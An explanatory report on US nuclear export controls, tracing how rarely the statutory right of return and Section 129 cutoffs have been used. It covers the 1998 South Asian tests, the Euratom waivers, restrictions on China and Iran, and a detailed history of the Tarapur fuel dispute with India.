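Suppose Norvia tests a bomb after running one large American-supplied reactor on American fuel for ten years, and the United States demands everything back.

Fresh fuel is relatively easy to return because assemblies that have never been in a reactor are only mildly radioactive. They travel by truck and ship in steel containers, much as they did when they were exported. They are also valuable, since another reactor of the same design might use them, or a plant could recover the uranium. Losing a year's supply from storage would hurt Norvia.

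Returning the spent fuel is a far larger job. A reactor of this size discharges about 20 tonnes a year, so after ten years Norvia has roughly 200 tonnes, containing about two tonnes of plutonium. At half a tonne of uranium per assembly, that is some 400 assemblies. Each gives off enough radiation to kill an unshielded person standing nearby, so workers load them under water into thick-walled transport casks. A large cask holds perhaps two dozen assemblies and weighs more than 100 tonnes when full. Moving Norvia's fuel would take about 17 cask loads, plus cranes, heavy vehicles and a port that could handle them. Newly discharged fuel usually has to cool in a pool for several years before it can be moved, so the latest batches would have to stay in Norvia regardless of what the two governments agreed.

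The US government would then have to find a licensed site for the casks. The country has no permanent repository for its own spent power-reactor fuel, most of which is stored in pools and casks at the plants that used it. The state where the site was located would probably object to taking another country's waste.

Separated plutonium is the most urgent material to recover and by far the easiest to carry. If Norvia had reprocessed all its fuel, the two tonnes of plutonium would be an oxide powder in sealed cans, which a single ship could carry with an armed escort. That would be enough for about 250 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of eight kilograms each. A government with a new weapons program would also be less willing to give up plutonium than any other material, and would find it the easiest to hide.

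Working out how much material must go back is harder when it came from several suppliers. Nobody can tell American uranium atoms from Australian ones after they have been through the same plant, so accountants track obligations instead, meaning how much of the material is subject to each supplier's conditions. Under the British agreement, if a third of the uranium in a reactor is American, US consent rights apply to a third of the plutonium the reactor makes, or to all of it if the reactor itself is American. The two governments would probably start from these same records to agree how much had to go back.

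The United States could legally recall the reactor vessel too, because the British text lists reactor pressure vessels among the equipment it covers. A large one is several hundred tonnes of steel inside a concrete building, and years of neutron bombardment have made the metal around the core radioactive. To return it, Norvia would have to shut down the plant, remove the fuel and dismantle much of what surrounds the vessel, which would take years and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States would get back only radioactive scrap. Taking the fuel and refusing to send more would stop the reactor at far lower cost, at least until another supplier stepped in.

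Section 123 gives the United States a right to require the return of nuclear exports, but not ownership of them. The fuel usually belongs to a power company, which has broken no promise and may have bank loans secured on the plant. The company's government would have to take the property under local law. The British agreement requires any return to comply with the laws of both countries, so a company could perhaps delay one in court.

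The British agreement sets the price at fair market value, which would produce odd results. Fresh fuel has a market price, but spent fuel is mostly a liability, and a buyer would normally want money to take it away. The agreement does not mention the cost of casks, ships and dismantling, or compensation for the electricity the plant would no longer generate. In Norvia's case the lost electricity could easily be the largest of these costs, and the company would have to bear it or recover it from its own government.

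## How often have these powers been used?

The public record contains no case in which a country had to return nuclear fuel because the United States invoked a right of return. It also contains no formal Section 129 finding against any country, including India and Pakistan. Since 1978, presidents, Congress and regulators have stopped or delayed nuclear trade with several partners, but nearly always by other means.

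### The tests of 1998

India announced three underground nuclear tests on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. Pakistan announced five on May 28 and a sixth on May 30. US law classed both as non-nuclear-weapon states, so the tests matched the first trigger in Section 129. President Clinton acted within two days each time, but under a statute other than Section 129.

President Clinton sanctioned India and Pakistan under Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, the part of the Glenn Amendment that deals with nuclear tests. The two-paragraph order against India, *Sanctions Against India for Detonation of a Nuclear Explosive Device* (White House, 1998), determines that India detonated a device on May 11 and directs agencies to impose the Section 102(b) sanctions. It does not mention the Atomic Energy Act. Clinton's *Memorandum on Sanctions Against Pakistan for Detonation of a Nuclear Device*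 (1998) repeats the wording for Pakistan.

These sanctions went far beyond nuclear trade. *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal analysis for Congress (Grimmett, 2001), lists them: an end to most foreign aid, arms sales and military financing; no US government credit or guarantees; US opposition to loans from the World Bank and similar institutions; a ban on US bank loans to the two governments, except to buy food; and a ban on exports of specified goods and technology. No president had used the provision before, and the administration did not announce until June 18 how it would carry out the sanctions.

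The Section 102(b) sanctions were the toughest American response to a nuclear test under these laws, and they lasted a little over three years. Clinton had less discretion over them than he would have had under Section 129. He could have delayed them for up to 30 days of congressional session, but chose not to, and he could not waive them on his own authority. The statute had no procedure for lifting the sanctions, so Congress had to loosen them itself. It started within two months, when farm exporters stood to lose government-backed sales. In October 1998 it let the president waive some of the sanctions for a year, and in October 1999 it removed the time limit. President Bush waived the remaining sanctions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although other laws still restricted aid to Pakistan.

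Clinton probably left Section 129 out of the two orders because there was nothing for it to stop. Neither country accepted full-scope safeguards, so Section 128 already barred exports of American reactors and fuel to both. The United States had cut off fuel for India's Tarapur reactors on that ground in 1980, according to Squassoni's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. The orders do not explain the omission, so this explanation is an inference from the law.

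The absence of a published finding is also only weak evidence that no president ever made one. Section 129 requires the president to send Congress any waiver, but it does not require the president to publish a finding or send it to Congress. The notes under the section in the U.S. Code list no findings, but they are not a complete record of presidential decisions. A finding could be in an unpublished memorandum, though it would be odd to keep one secret, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to know about it to refuse licenses.

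The closest example in the published record is a waiver. In September 2008, as Congress considered the nuclear agreement with India, President Bush waived Section 129 for anything India had done before July 18, 2005, the day he announced he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. He also waived the section's trigger for continuing weapons work. He issued both waivers under the Hyde Act, the special law for India, so he did not have to use Section 129's own waiver procedure.

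The 2008 waiver does not prove that a finding about the 1998 tests existed. Section 129 puts no time limit on past conduct, so without the waiver any later president could have made a finding about those tests and stopped the new trade. Companies planning to sell reactors to India therefore had good reason to want the waiver even if no finding had been made.

### Euratom: one halt and sixteen waivers

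Western Europe lost American supply within weeks of the 1978 Act, although no European government had done anything new. The Act made exports conditional on a US right to consent to reprocessing, which American agreements with Euratom did not provide. Congress allowed trade to continue for two years if Euratom agreed within thirty days to renegotiate.

Gerard Smith, Carter's non-proliferation envoy, expected Euratom to agree but warned the president of resentment in Europe, in *Letter From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith*. On the day of the deadline, NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported that Roy Jenkins, president of the European Commission, was reasonably sure of avoiding an embargo but thought the Community might miss the deadline. The Community did miss it, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *HFR/LFR Petten*, a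 Dutch account of the research reactors at Petten.

Euratom agreed to talks in July, so the halt lasted about three months. It is hard to establish how much fuel was held up. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's audit agency, refers only to "temporary disruptions in nuclear trade with allies". A power station that refuels every year or two could usually wait three months. Research reactors often kept smaller stocks, so they were probably more vulnerable to the delay.

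The two-year grace period ended on March 10, 1980, and no new agreement was close. From then on, the president could extend the exemption for twelve months at a time, on nearly the same grounds as a Section 129 waiver. Four presidents did so sixteen times, without missing a year. Carter (1980), in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, explained the problem to the leaders of both houses, and he issued the first extension that February. Clinton (1995), in *Executive Order 12955—Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM*, issued the last and listed the fifteen before it.

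These were waivers of an export criterion under Section 126, so they do not count as uses of Section 129, but they show how presidents apply such a test to a close ally. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that a break in cooperation would end any chance of progress in the talks and cause serious problems in the wider relationship. A president could make that argument every year, and it was just as strong after years of talks.

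The waivers also irritated the Europeans they were meant to reassure. According to *Atomic rumblings*, a contemporary account of the dispute, Euratom members thought the United States was going back on a binding agreement by making their supply depend on a yearly decision. GAO suggested as early as 1981 that Congress drop the annual requirement because it might serve no useful purpose, but Congress kept it.

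Trade then lapsed anyway because the old agreements expired on December 31, 1995, not because of anyone's conduct. The two sides had signed a replacement in November, but by the dates Kerr and Nikitin give, it did not take effect until April 12, 1996. For a little over three months, about as long as the 1978 halt, the United States had no agreement under which to license new exports of reactors or fuel to most of Western Europe.

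### China: a bar written by Congress

Congress barred licenses under the 1985 agreement with China for more than twelve years, without any presidential finding. To lift the bar, the president had to certify peaceful use and report on China's non-proliferation policies. Squassoni attributes the delay in lifting it to China's nuclear transfers to Pakistan. Those transfers resemble the conduct covered by Section 129's trigger for helping another state toward a bomb, but a finding would again have stopped no exports, because licenses were already barred.

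In February 1990, Congress also formally suspended nuclear cooperation with China in response to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square the previous June, which had nothing to do with reactors. A president who wanted to open the trade now had to satisfy both this law and the earlier one, as Clinton did in January 1998.

In the meantime, China bought French reactors for Daya Bay in the 1980s, and Canadian and Russian ones in the 1990s. American companies missed those years of the market, and Westinghouse did not sell China its first reactors until 2007. But in October 1997, shortly before Clinton's certification, the United States did get a promise from Chinese leaders not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. China wanted American technology, so withholding it probably helped, but China also wanted a successful summit in Washington that month, and nobody can say how much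 each mattered.

### Iran's undelivered fuel

The United States supplied Iran with a small research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 and ran on highly enriched American uranium. Iran ordered more fuel before the 1979 revolution, but the United States never delivered it. Iranian officials have complained ever since that Iran had paid for it.

Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979, and in April 1980 Carter banned nearly all exports to Iran. This allowed Washington to withhold the fuel without needing a nuclear statute. Washington also did not need to formally terminate its nuclear agreement with Iran, which *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (Aftergood 2015) lists among the agreements that lapsed, along with those with Israel, Venezuela and Vietnam.

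The reactor kept running. Argentina converted it to use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent and delivered about 115 kilograms of that fuel in 1993. When this supply ran low in 2009, Iran asked the IAEA to help it find more. The United States, France and Russia offered finished fuel in exchange for most of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, but the deal collapsed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent itself and said the reactor needed it.

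The 1979 cutoff only partly explains this. Iran had built its enrichment program for other reasons, and the exchange failed because each side mistrusted the other over timing and quantities. But the undelivered fuel gave Iran a grievance it could document, and the reactor gave it a civilian reason for a step that covers most of the work of reaching weapons-grade material.

### An agreement withdrawn and licenses suspended

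American and Russian officials signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in Moscow on May 6, 2008, and President Bush sent it to Congress a week later. Russian troops entered Georgia in August. On September 8, Bush told Congress that his earlier determination in favor of the agreement no longer had effect. Section 123 requires such a determination, so the agreement could not go forward even if Congress supported it.

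The reversal required only one message, with no vote, no waiting period and no accusation that Russia had committed a nuclear offense. President Obama undid it just as easily by resubmitting the same text in May 2010, and the agreement entered into force on January 11, 2011. Russia lost a little over two years of possible cooperation but no existing supply under the agreement. Because the loss was so small, we can learn little from the episode about whether withholding cooperation could have changed Russian policy in Georgia.

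The more recent cases concern licenses for exports to China. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its general license for exports of radioactive materials and deuterium to China General Nuclear, a state-owned reactor company. A general license lets exporters ship certain goods, usually in small quantities, without applying each time. Exporters could still apply for specific licenses, which the Commission reviews case by case. In August 2023 the Commission also began requiring specific licenses for exports of several nuclear materials to anywhere in China.

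The 2025 suspensions had a different motive. In June, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had suspended licenses to sell parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants. The two governments were in a trade dispute, and Washington also restricted exports of jet engines and chip-design software. It lifted several of these restrictions in July after a trade deal, but it is unclear whether it restored all the nuclear licenses at the same time.

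Neither suspension affected the agreement with China, which runs until 2045. The Commerce Department's action did not fall under that agreement. Kerr and Nikitin explain that exports of nuclear-related dual-use goods (items with both nuclear and other uses) do not require a cooperation agreement, and that the Commerce Department licenses them separately. A president can therefore restrict exports to a reactor program without using any power in the Atomic Energy Act, and ease the restrictions as part of a bargain about something else.

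### Fuel that did come back

At the end of March 1975, days before North Vietnamese forces took the town of Da Lat, American specialists removed the fuel from a small research reactor there and flew it out of the country. The United States had supplied the reactor to South Vietnam, which had run it since 1963. This is the closest the United States has come to recovering nuclear fuel from a hostile government, but it did not have to demand the fuel from North Vietnam, because South Vietnam still held the site. The United States also did not use the right of return that Section 123 now requires, since Congress did not create that requirement until 1978.

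The operation was possible because the reactor's core was small enough to be flown out, unlike the spent fuel of a large power reactor. Removing the fuel did not shut the reactor down permanently, because the Soviet Union helped Vietnam rebuild it, and it restarted in the 1980s with Soviet fuel.

Countries have returned much larger amounts of American fuel by consent. The United States exported highly enriched uranium to research reactors for decades and took some of the spent fuel back. According to the Dutch history of Petten, the reactor's used fuel went to Belgium for reprocessing until the 1978 Act, after which it had to go to the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. American willingness to take fuel back varied, however. The Carter administration also offered to store limited quantities of other foreign spent fuel, but GAO found in 1981 that the offer had lost credibility after three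 years without follow-through.

In 1996 the Department of Energy started a new program to take back fuel, open to research reactors in about forty countries. Richer countries paid a fee, and the United States covered the costs for poorer ones. By the early 2010s the program had recovered somewhat more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium, a fraction of the roughly 17.5 tonnes of American material that the department's inspector general had counted abroad in 2004. Only 5.2 tonnes of that was eligible, and he expected about half of the eligible material to come back, because many operators preferred to keep their fuel or had other plans for it.

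Returning nuclear material can take more than two years even when both governments are in favor. In March 2014, Japan agreed to send the United States all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium from a research facility at Tokai, including 331 kilograms of plutonium, some of it originally from Britain and France. Armed ships carried the material, which reached South Carolina in June 2016, 27 months after the announcement. Spent power-reactor fuel would have been far harder to move.

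None of these transfers was made in response to a demand triggered by misconduct, so they don't contradict the claim that, as far as the public record shows, the United States has never invoked the right of return.

India comes closer to testing the claim than Vietnam does. When India tested nuclear devices in 1998, it still held spent American fuel from Tarapur. But the agreement that had governed the fuel dated from 1963, fifteen years before Congress required such agreements to include a right of return after a nuclear test. The sanctions Clinton imposed did not include a demand for the fuel. Grimmett notes that Congress meant the Section 102(b) sanctions to be "prospective", which suits a ban on future aid and exports better than a claim on goods delivered long before.

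| Country | Year | Power or channel | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | 1975 | Evacuation, before the statutory right of return | US specialists flew out the Da Lat reactor's fuel | Reactor restarted in the 1980s with Soviet fuel |
| Euratom | 1978 | Export condition in the 1978 Act | Exports halted for about three months | Euratom agreed to talks |
| Iran | 1979–80 | Non-delivery, then a general trade embargo | The United States withheld fuel for the Tehran reactor | Argentina supplied fuel in 1993; Iran enriched its own from 2010 |
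| India | 1980 | Section 128, full-scope safeguards | The United States cut off fuel for Tarapur | Other suppliers filled the gap |
| Euratom | 1980–95 | Waivers under Section 126 | Presidents signed sixteen yearly extensions | Trade continued; new agreement in 1996 |
| China | 1985–98 | Two acts of Congress | Congress barred licenses, then suspended cooperation | Clinton met the conditions in 1998 |
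| Research reactors in many countries | 1996 onward | Voluntary return | The United States took back highly enriched uranium | Over a tonne recovered by the early 2010s |
| India and Pakistan | 1998 | Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act; no published Section 129 finding | Clinton cut aid, arms sales, credit and some exports | Congress and two presidents eased the sanctions by 2001 |
| Russia | 2008 | Withdrawal of the determination that Section 123 requires | Bush stopped the agreement before it took effect | Obama revived it; in force in 2011 |
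| India | 2008 | Waiver of Section 129 under the Hyde Act | Bush excused conduct before July 18, 2005 | Nuclear agreement took effect that December |
| China | 2021 | NRC suspension of a general license | Exporters to one company needed specific licenses | NRC tightened the rules for all of China in 2023 |
| China | 2025 | Commerce Department license suspensions | Sales of power-plant parts stopped during a trade dispute | Related restrictions eased in July; status of all nuclear licenses unclear |

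### Why so rarely?

The simplest explanation is that few countries have done the things the laws describe. This almost fully accounts for the record on nuclear tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries not classed as nuclear-weapon states under US law that have openly tested since 1978, and none of them was buying American reactors or fuel at the time. The same explanation applies to the right of return, which in its statutory form can be used only after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards. No country holding American goods under an agreement with that clause is known to have done either.

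It works less well for the wider triggers in Section 129. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 2005, but Iran had received no American fuel for decades. South Korea is a harder case because American trade with it was large. In 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA's board expressed concern but did not declare non-compliance, and American nuclear exports continued. A president could have found that the experiments were a material violation, but no such finding has been published.

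The events of 1998 suggest that presidential discretion alone doesn't explain this. Section 102(b) also depends on a presidential determination, and Clinton made his for India and Pakistan within two days of each country's tests. Both countries had announced the tests, however, so he had little to interpret. South Korea's milligrams of uranium left far more room for judgment. Discretion probably matters most when the facts are disputed or the breach is small, which is also when a president would be most tempted to protect an ally.

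Euratom gives some direct evidence about allies, because the same partner faced two different rules. In 1978 exports would stop unless Euratom acted by a deadline, which it missed, so they stopped. From 1980 a president could keep exports going with a signature, and every president signed. Europe's importance to the United States had hardly changed in those two years, but the president could now prevent a halt.

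The bars on China and India fit this pattern. Congress had already closed the trade, and someone else had to satisfy the conditions for opening it. Under Section 129, by contrast, trade continues until the president decides to stop it. The comparison is imperfect because Congress wrote its bar on China out of distrust. But the automatic rule also halted trade with Western Europe, which Congress did not distrust.

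The effect of lost sales is much harder to isolate. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found little evidence that the 1978 Act had cost American companies export orders, although customers complained about delays. The 1981 review could not determine the Act's effect on competitiveness. Both studies examined the law's effect on sales, not whether fear of losing sales held presidents back. A president worried about losing a reactor order would have little reason to write that down, because it is not a legal ground for a waiver. He could cite non-proliferation or the alliance instead, so his stated reasons would look the same whether or not sales mattered to him.

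There is better evidence that officials prefer tools that are politically easier to use. Bush stopped the Russian agreement with one message, Carter's embargo covered Iran's fuel along with everything else, and the Commerce Department could suspend licenses for China without accusing it of a nuclear violation. Regulators can also delay licenses. GAO counted 280 licenses for major nuclear exports in roughly the first three years after the 1978 Act, and found that the vast majority of major exports had missed the legal time limits. Most delays arose because the recipient had not met American conditions, because of problems with a particular country, or because an agency still had questions. A slow license may put much the same pressure on a customer waiting for fuel as a refusal would, without a president having to announce and defend a cutoff.

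In 2010 Congress added another tool by barring nuclear licenses for countries whose companies the United States had sanctioned for certain nuclear weapons-related dealings with Iran, though the president can waive the ban. Because many narrower restrictions are available, a formal Section 129 finding is useful mainly to a president who wants to stop all nuclear exports to a country and say publicly why.

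A list of uses can't show whether the threat of a cutoff deterred violations. There would be no findings if the threat had persuaded every American customer to comply, but there would also be none if it had persuaded nobody and the countries inclined to test had bought their fuel elsewhere. GAO faced this problem in 1981. Since the Act, no further country had acknowledged a test and twelve more had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Pakistan appeared to be working toward a bomb. GAO could not say how far American policy had influenced any of this.

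## What happened when the United States withheld fuel from Tarapur?

The United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station in the early 1980s because India refused to accept full-scope safeguards. India never accepted them, and the station kept running, mostly on fuel from other countries. The spent American fuel stayed in India under inspection.

### The bargain of 1963

Tarapur is on the coast about 100 kilometers north of Mumbai. General Electric supplied its two reactors, which started up in 1969 and had a combined output of about 380 megawatts. IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints the reactors' cooperation agreement, which took effect on October 25, 1963, and was to last thirty years.

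The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed. India promised to buy it from nobody else, and to run the station only on that uranium and the plutonium made from it. India also accepted safeguards on the reactors, but it wrote into the agreement that it did so because the station would use only American fuel, and safeguards on that fuel would cover the reactors anyway. The same sentence records that the United States took a different position. This wording later helped India argue that its duties depended on American deliveries.

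France offered India reactors without safeguards, according to Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, but India preferred the American loan. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, said at the U.S. Senate (1980) hearings on Tarapur that the loan gave India forty years to repay, with a ten-year grace period and 0.75 percent interest.

The 1963 agreement already allowed the United States to end it and demand the return of its equipment and the safeguarded material if India broke the safeguards terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Unlike agreements under today's Section 123, it did not make a nuclear test in itself a ground for return. It also did not say what India could do if the United States stopped deliveries.

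### Why India said the 1974 test broke no promise

The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from the Canadian-supplied research reactor, not from Tarapur. India therefore held that it had kept all its promises about Tarapur, and the State Department agreed about where the plutonium came from.

For the American heavy water in the Canadian reactor, India relied on its claim that the explosion was peaceful. But Senator John Glenn pointed out at the Senate hearings that the United States had told India in writing, four years before the test, that no American material could go into any nuclear explosive. Rowen accused Indian officials of lying when they claimed that the device was entirely Indian. The State Department had at first backed India's account, but according to *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (Sarkar, 2019), the Ford administration could no longer deny by the summer of 1976 that India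 might have used American material.

The Tarapur agreement had a similar gap. It barred India from using American material for "atomic weapons", which it defined as devices whose principal purpose was to be a weapon or to help develop one. A government could argue that this definition did not cover an explosive device for digging canals. After the test, the United States obtained a clarification that India would use the fuel only at Tarapur, which ruled out using it in any explosive, and continued to ship fuel.

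### A new condition on an old contract

In 1978, Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. IAEA inspectors had covered Tarapur since 1971, but India did not meet the condition because of its other plants, which the 1963 agreement did not mention. To keep receiving fuel for Tarapur, India would have had to open its whole civilian program to inspection.

In October 1982, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament that an American law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963, so the United States had to keep supplying fuel until 1993 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). American officials replied that Congress would not allow it.

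The agreement gives India's argument some support. Its article on equipment sales subjects those sales to American laws and license requirements, but its article on fuel has no such wording and refers only to a supply contract. Still, under American law a later statute overrides an earlier agreement. Congress could therefore forbid the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license the fuel, even if this put the United States in breach of its promise to India.

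### Two license fights

President Carter overrode the Commission in 1978 and 1980 under Section 126, which lets a president authorize an export that the Commission has not licensed. Section 129 did not apply, because it covers only conduct after March 10, 1978.

| | 1978 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 7,638 kg | 39,718 kg, plus replacement parts |
| NRC vote | Tied 2–2 on April 20 | 5–0 against on May 16 |
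| Carter's order | April 27 | June 19 |
| House vote on blocking the export | Failed, 181–227 | Passed, 298–98 |
| Senate vote on blocking the export | Could not have blocked it without the House | Failed, 46–48 |

The 1978 case came up six weeks after Carter signed the new Act. Carter argued in his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (White House), that the United States had contracted years earlier to supply this fuel and that refusing it would ruin the chance of persuading India to accept full-scope safeguards. The Act allowed about two years for such talks, and he wanted to use that time. The House accepted this, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978) records the margin.

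India had broken off the talks by 1980. Indira Gandhi had returned as prime minister that January, and according to Rowen, she asserted India's right to make nuclear explosives more bluntly than Morarji Desai's government had in the late 1970s.

Two more applications, filed in September 1978 and August 1979, were then waiting, each for a year's supply of fuel. Section 128 applied the new condition to applications filed after September 10, 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" after March 10, 1980. Both applications were filed before the September cutoff, but neither shipment had left by March 10.

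The Commission took March 10 as a deadline for the shipment itself. Otherwise, it argued, an exporter could apply in 1975, wait until 1985 for the executive branch's opinion, and still escape the condition. The State Department's lawyers thought the condition's application depended on when the parties had planned to ship. They pointed out that Congress had considered a fixed date for exports and dropped it in a compromise with the administration. They also argued that India should not lose its fuel because American agencies had been slow.

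The State Department probably had the better reading of "would occur", but the Commission's reading fitted the purpose of the Act. Very few exports depended on which reading was right. Apart from India's, the department listed only applications for Argentina, Spain and South Africa as pending since before the September date.

Carter adopted his lawyers' view in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980). He said the shipments fell within the grace period, so his order set no precedent for excusing a country from full-scope safeguards. He still had to find that withholding the fuel would seriously harm American non-proliferation goals or endanger American security, and he found both.

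His main argument was that if the United States stopped deliveries, India could say that the agreement was broken and that it was free to reprocess the fuel it already had. Continued supply would keep safeguards and American controls in place. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Iran. The State Department added in a fact sheet that India might withdraw Tarapur from IAEA safeguards, which no country had yet done with any facility, and that the Soviet Union might become the supplier.

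At the Senate hearings, Glenn replied that it would be extremely hard to refuse any other country after sending fuel to India. Rowen thought the shipment would gain the United States almost nothing, because Indian governments had defended their right to make explosives since the 1950s and would not change their position over Tarapur. He was not worried about a Soviet sale either, because the Soviet Union generally required customers to return their spent fuel, a stricter policy than that of the United States.

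A resolution to stop the export needed only a simple majority in each chamber, since the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Chadha*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* (1980), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8 to 7 against the sale on September 10, and the full House rejected it on September 18. The Michigan Daily's *India to receive uranium* (1980) reported that Carter telephoned senators himself. On September 24 the Senate voted, by a margin of two, not to block the sale.

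Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had made a concession two weeks earlier, on the day the Senate committee voted. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980), he promised in a letter that the administration would not authorize the second shipment until Tarapur needed the fuel, would consult Congress first, and would not send the fuel if India tested another nuclear device.

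### How France became the supplier

One of the two shipments reached India in late 1980, but the other never came. Muskie's promises had already allowed the United States to hold back the second shipment without publicly refusing to send it, and by 1982 American officials were telling India that domestic law prevented them from supplying any more fuel.

Because supply ended gradually, accounts give different dates for the cutoff. Squassoni dates it to 1980, although a shipment arrived late that year. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney 2010) puts it in the mid-1970s, which is too early.

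Rao told parliament that India had considered abrogating the agreement but wanted to keep it because parts of it benefited India. India could not simply turn to another supplier, since it had promised to use only American fuel. It could claim that the American default had released it from that promise, but this might have ended the whole agreement, and a new supplier might have wanted stricter terms. Rowen quoted an Indian journalist who expected a new supplier to demand them.

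In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel in its place. France had no law like the 1978 Act and did not then insist on full-scope safeguards. The 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards agreement would otherwise stay as they were. India would get fuel without opening its other plants to inspection, and the United States would keep its controls on the fuel it had already delivered without asking Congress for another exception.

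The French nearly upset this arrangement. They accepted that India could reprocess the fuel, according to Rao, but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. India had already refused the same demand from the United States. Members of parliament asked why India was still defending an agreement the Americans would not honor. One, Piloo Mody, said the government should make the fuel at home, and another, Jaswant Singh, complained that France had failed for years to deliver fuel for a different Indian reactor.

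India and the United States amended their cooperation agreement on November 30, 1982, according to the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*. IDSA's *The Franco-Indian Quest for an Independent Nuclear Policy, 1950–1974* gives 1983 as the year France took over supplying the fuel.

### Who kept the spent fuel?

The 1963 agreement gave India ownership of the uranium it bought, and surplus fuel had to stay at Tarapur unless the two governments agreed otherwise. Rowen estimated that by 1980 the spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 125 bombs by the IAEA's benchmark. He expected the amount to reach two tonnes by 1993 if fuel supply continued.

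Rowen called the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel a "hostage". India maintained that if the United States stopped sending fuel, India could do as it liked with the plutonium. Each American shipment therefore helped keep the plutonium from earlier shipments under restrictions, but also added to the stock that India could later threaten to use. Rowen considered the threat blackmail and thought the United States should send more fuel only if it got the spent fuel back.

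American officials had considered bringing the spent fuel back to the United States a couple of years earlier. Rowen recalled that they dropped the idea because shipping casks were in short supply and storing foreign spent fuel in the United States was controversial. He suggested paying for the fuel by canceling part of the loan. India had repaid $11 million of the $72 million it borrowed. The United States did not make the fuel's return a condition of the 1980 shipment.

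The United States could not easily have demanded the fuel back under the agreement. The right of return applied only if India broke the safeguards terms, and India had kept them at Tarapur. The United States also had the first option to buy any plutonium India did not need for its peaceful program, but India could always say it needed all of it for future reactor fuel.

Reprocessing was harder to settle. The agreement let India reprocess the fuel in its own plants once the two governments jointly determined that safeguards would work there. Washington treated this requirement as a right to refuse, but Rao said in 1982 that India had never accepted that interpretation. The State Department had warned that after a cutoff India might claim to be free of the American veto. India did not act on that claim while the agreement lasted.

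### What happened when the agreement expired?

France stopped supplying Tarapur in 1993. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to push India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). France had joined the treaty itself in 1992. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, also required full-scope safeguards for new sales.

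The cooperation agreement ended on October 24, 1993, and the safeguards agreement ended with it. In a news item reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that expiry would automatically lift safeguards from Tarapur and let India reprocess the spent fuel as its own property. An American official denied that India would have any legal right to reprocess it.

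India offered to continue the inspections, although on its own reading of the agreement it could now have ended them. IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994) quotes a letter India sent in August 1993, two months before the agreement expired. In it, India said it planned to run Tarapur for many more years, if necessary on a mix of uranium and plutonium oxides, and to reprocess the spent fuel soon to obtain the plutonium. It said it would voluntarily keep the material under safeguards.

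After two temporary extensions, a permanent arrangement took effect on March 1, 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) is stricter than the 1963 terms in two ways. It bars India from using the material for "any nuclear explosive device", so India cannot excuse a test by calling it peaceful. It also has no fixed end date and lasts until safeguards have ended on every item it covers, unless India and the IAEA agree to end it sooner.

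However, the United States was no longer a party, and the new text omitted its right of return. Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported that Washington had conceded India's right to reprocess the Tarapur fuel. If so, the concession had little effect. American-origin spent fuel was still at Tarapur in 2010. According to Chellaney, a new arrangement that year allowed India to reprocess it only in two new plants under IAEA inspection.

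### Did the cutoff do India much harm?

One view is that the cutoff did India little harm and that India learned from it not to rely on a single supplier. The reactors were still operating in 2019, fifty years after they started up, and India was never without fuel for long enough to abandon the station.

But India did lose electricity before the final cutoff. By September 1978, according to the State Department's lawyers, late American deliveries had forced the operators to run the reactors at reduced capacity in a region already short of power. The previous year's fuel had to be flown in. By August 1979 the station had almost no fresh fuel left, and in 1982 an Indian member of parliament said output was 40 to 50 percent of capacity.

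These figures probably overstate the effect of the dispute. Rowen believed in 1980 that India had several years' fuel and was exaggerating the shortage. India's prime minister later reportedly said that the stock would last until 1984. One year's supply, received in late 1980, could hardly have lasted that long even at half output, so India probably had more in reserve than the State Department's account suggests. More American fuel also would not have prevented the reactors' technical problems or India's later decision to reduce the rating of each from about 210 to 160 megawatts.

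The evidence is mixed on whether the Tarapur dispute taught India to avoid depending on foreign fuel. India's plan to burn plutonium at Tarapur would have reduced its need for imported uranium, and the dispute shaped the fuel guarantees it sought in the 2007 agreement with the United States. But India had long planned to run most of its reactors on its own natural uranium, and Canada had already ended nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, so the dispute confirmed a policy that India already had for other reasons.

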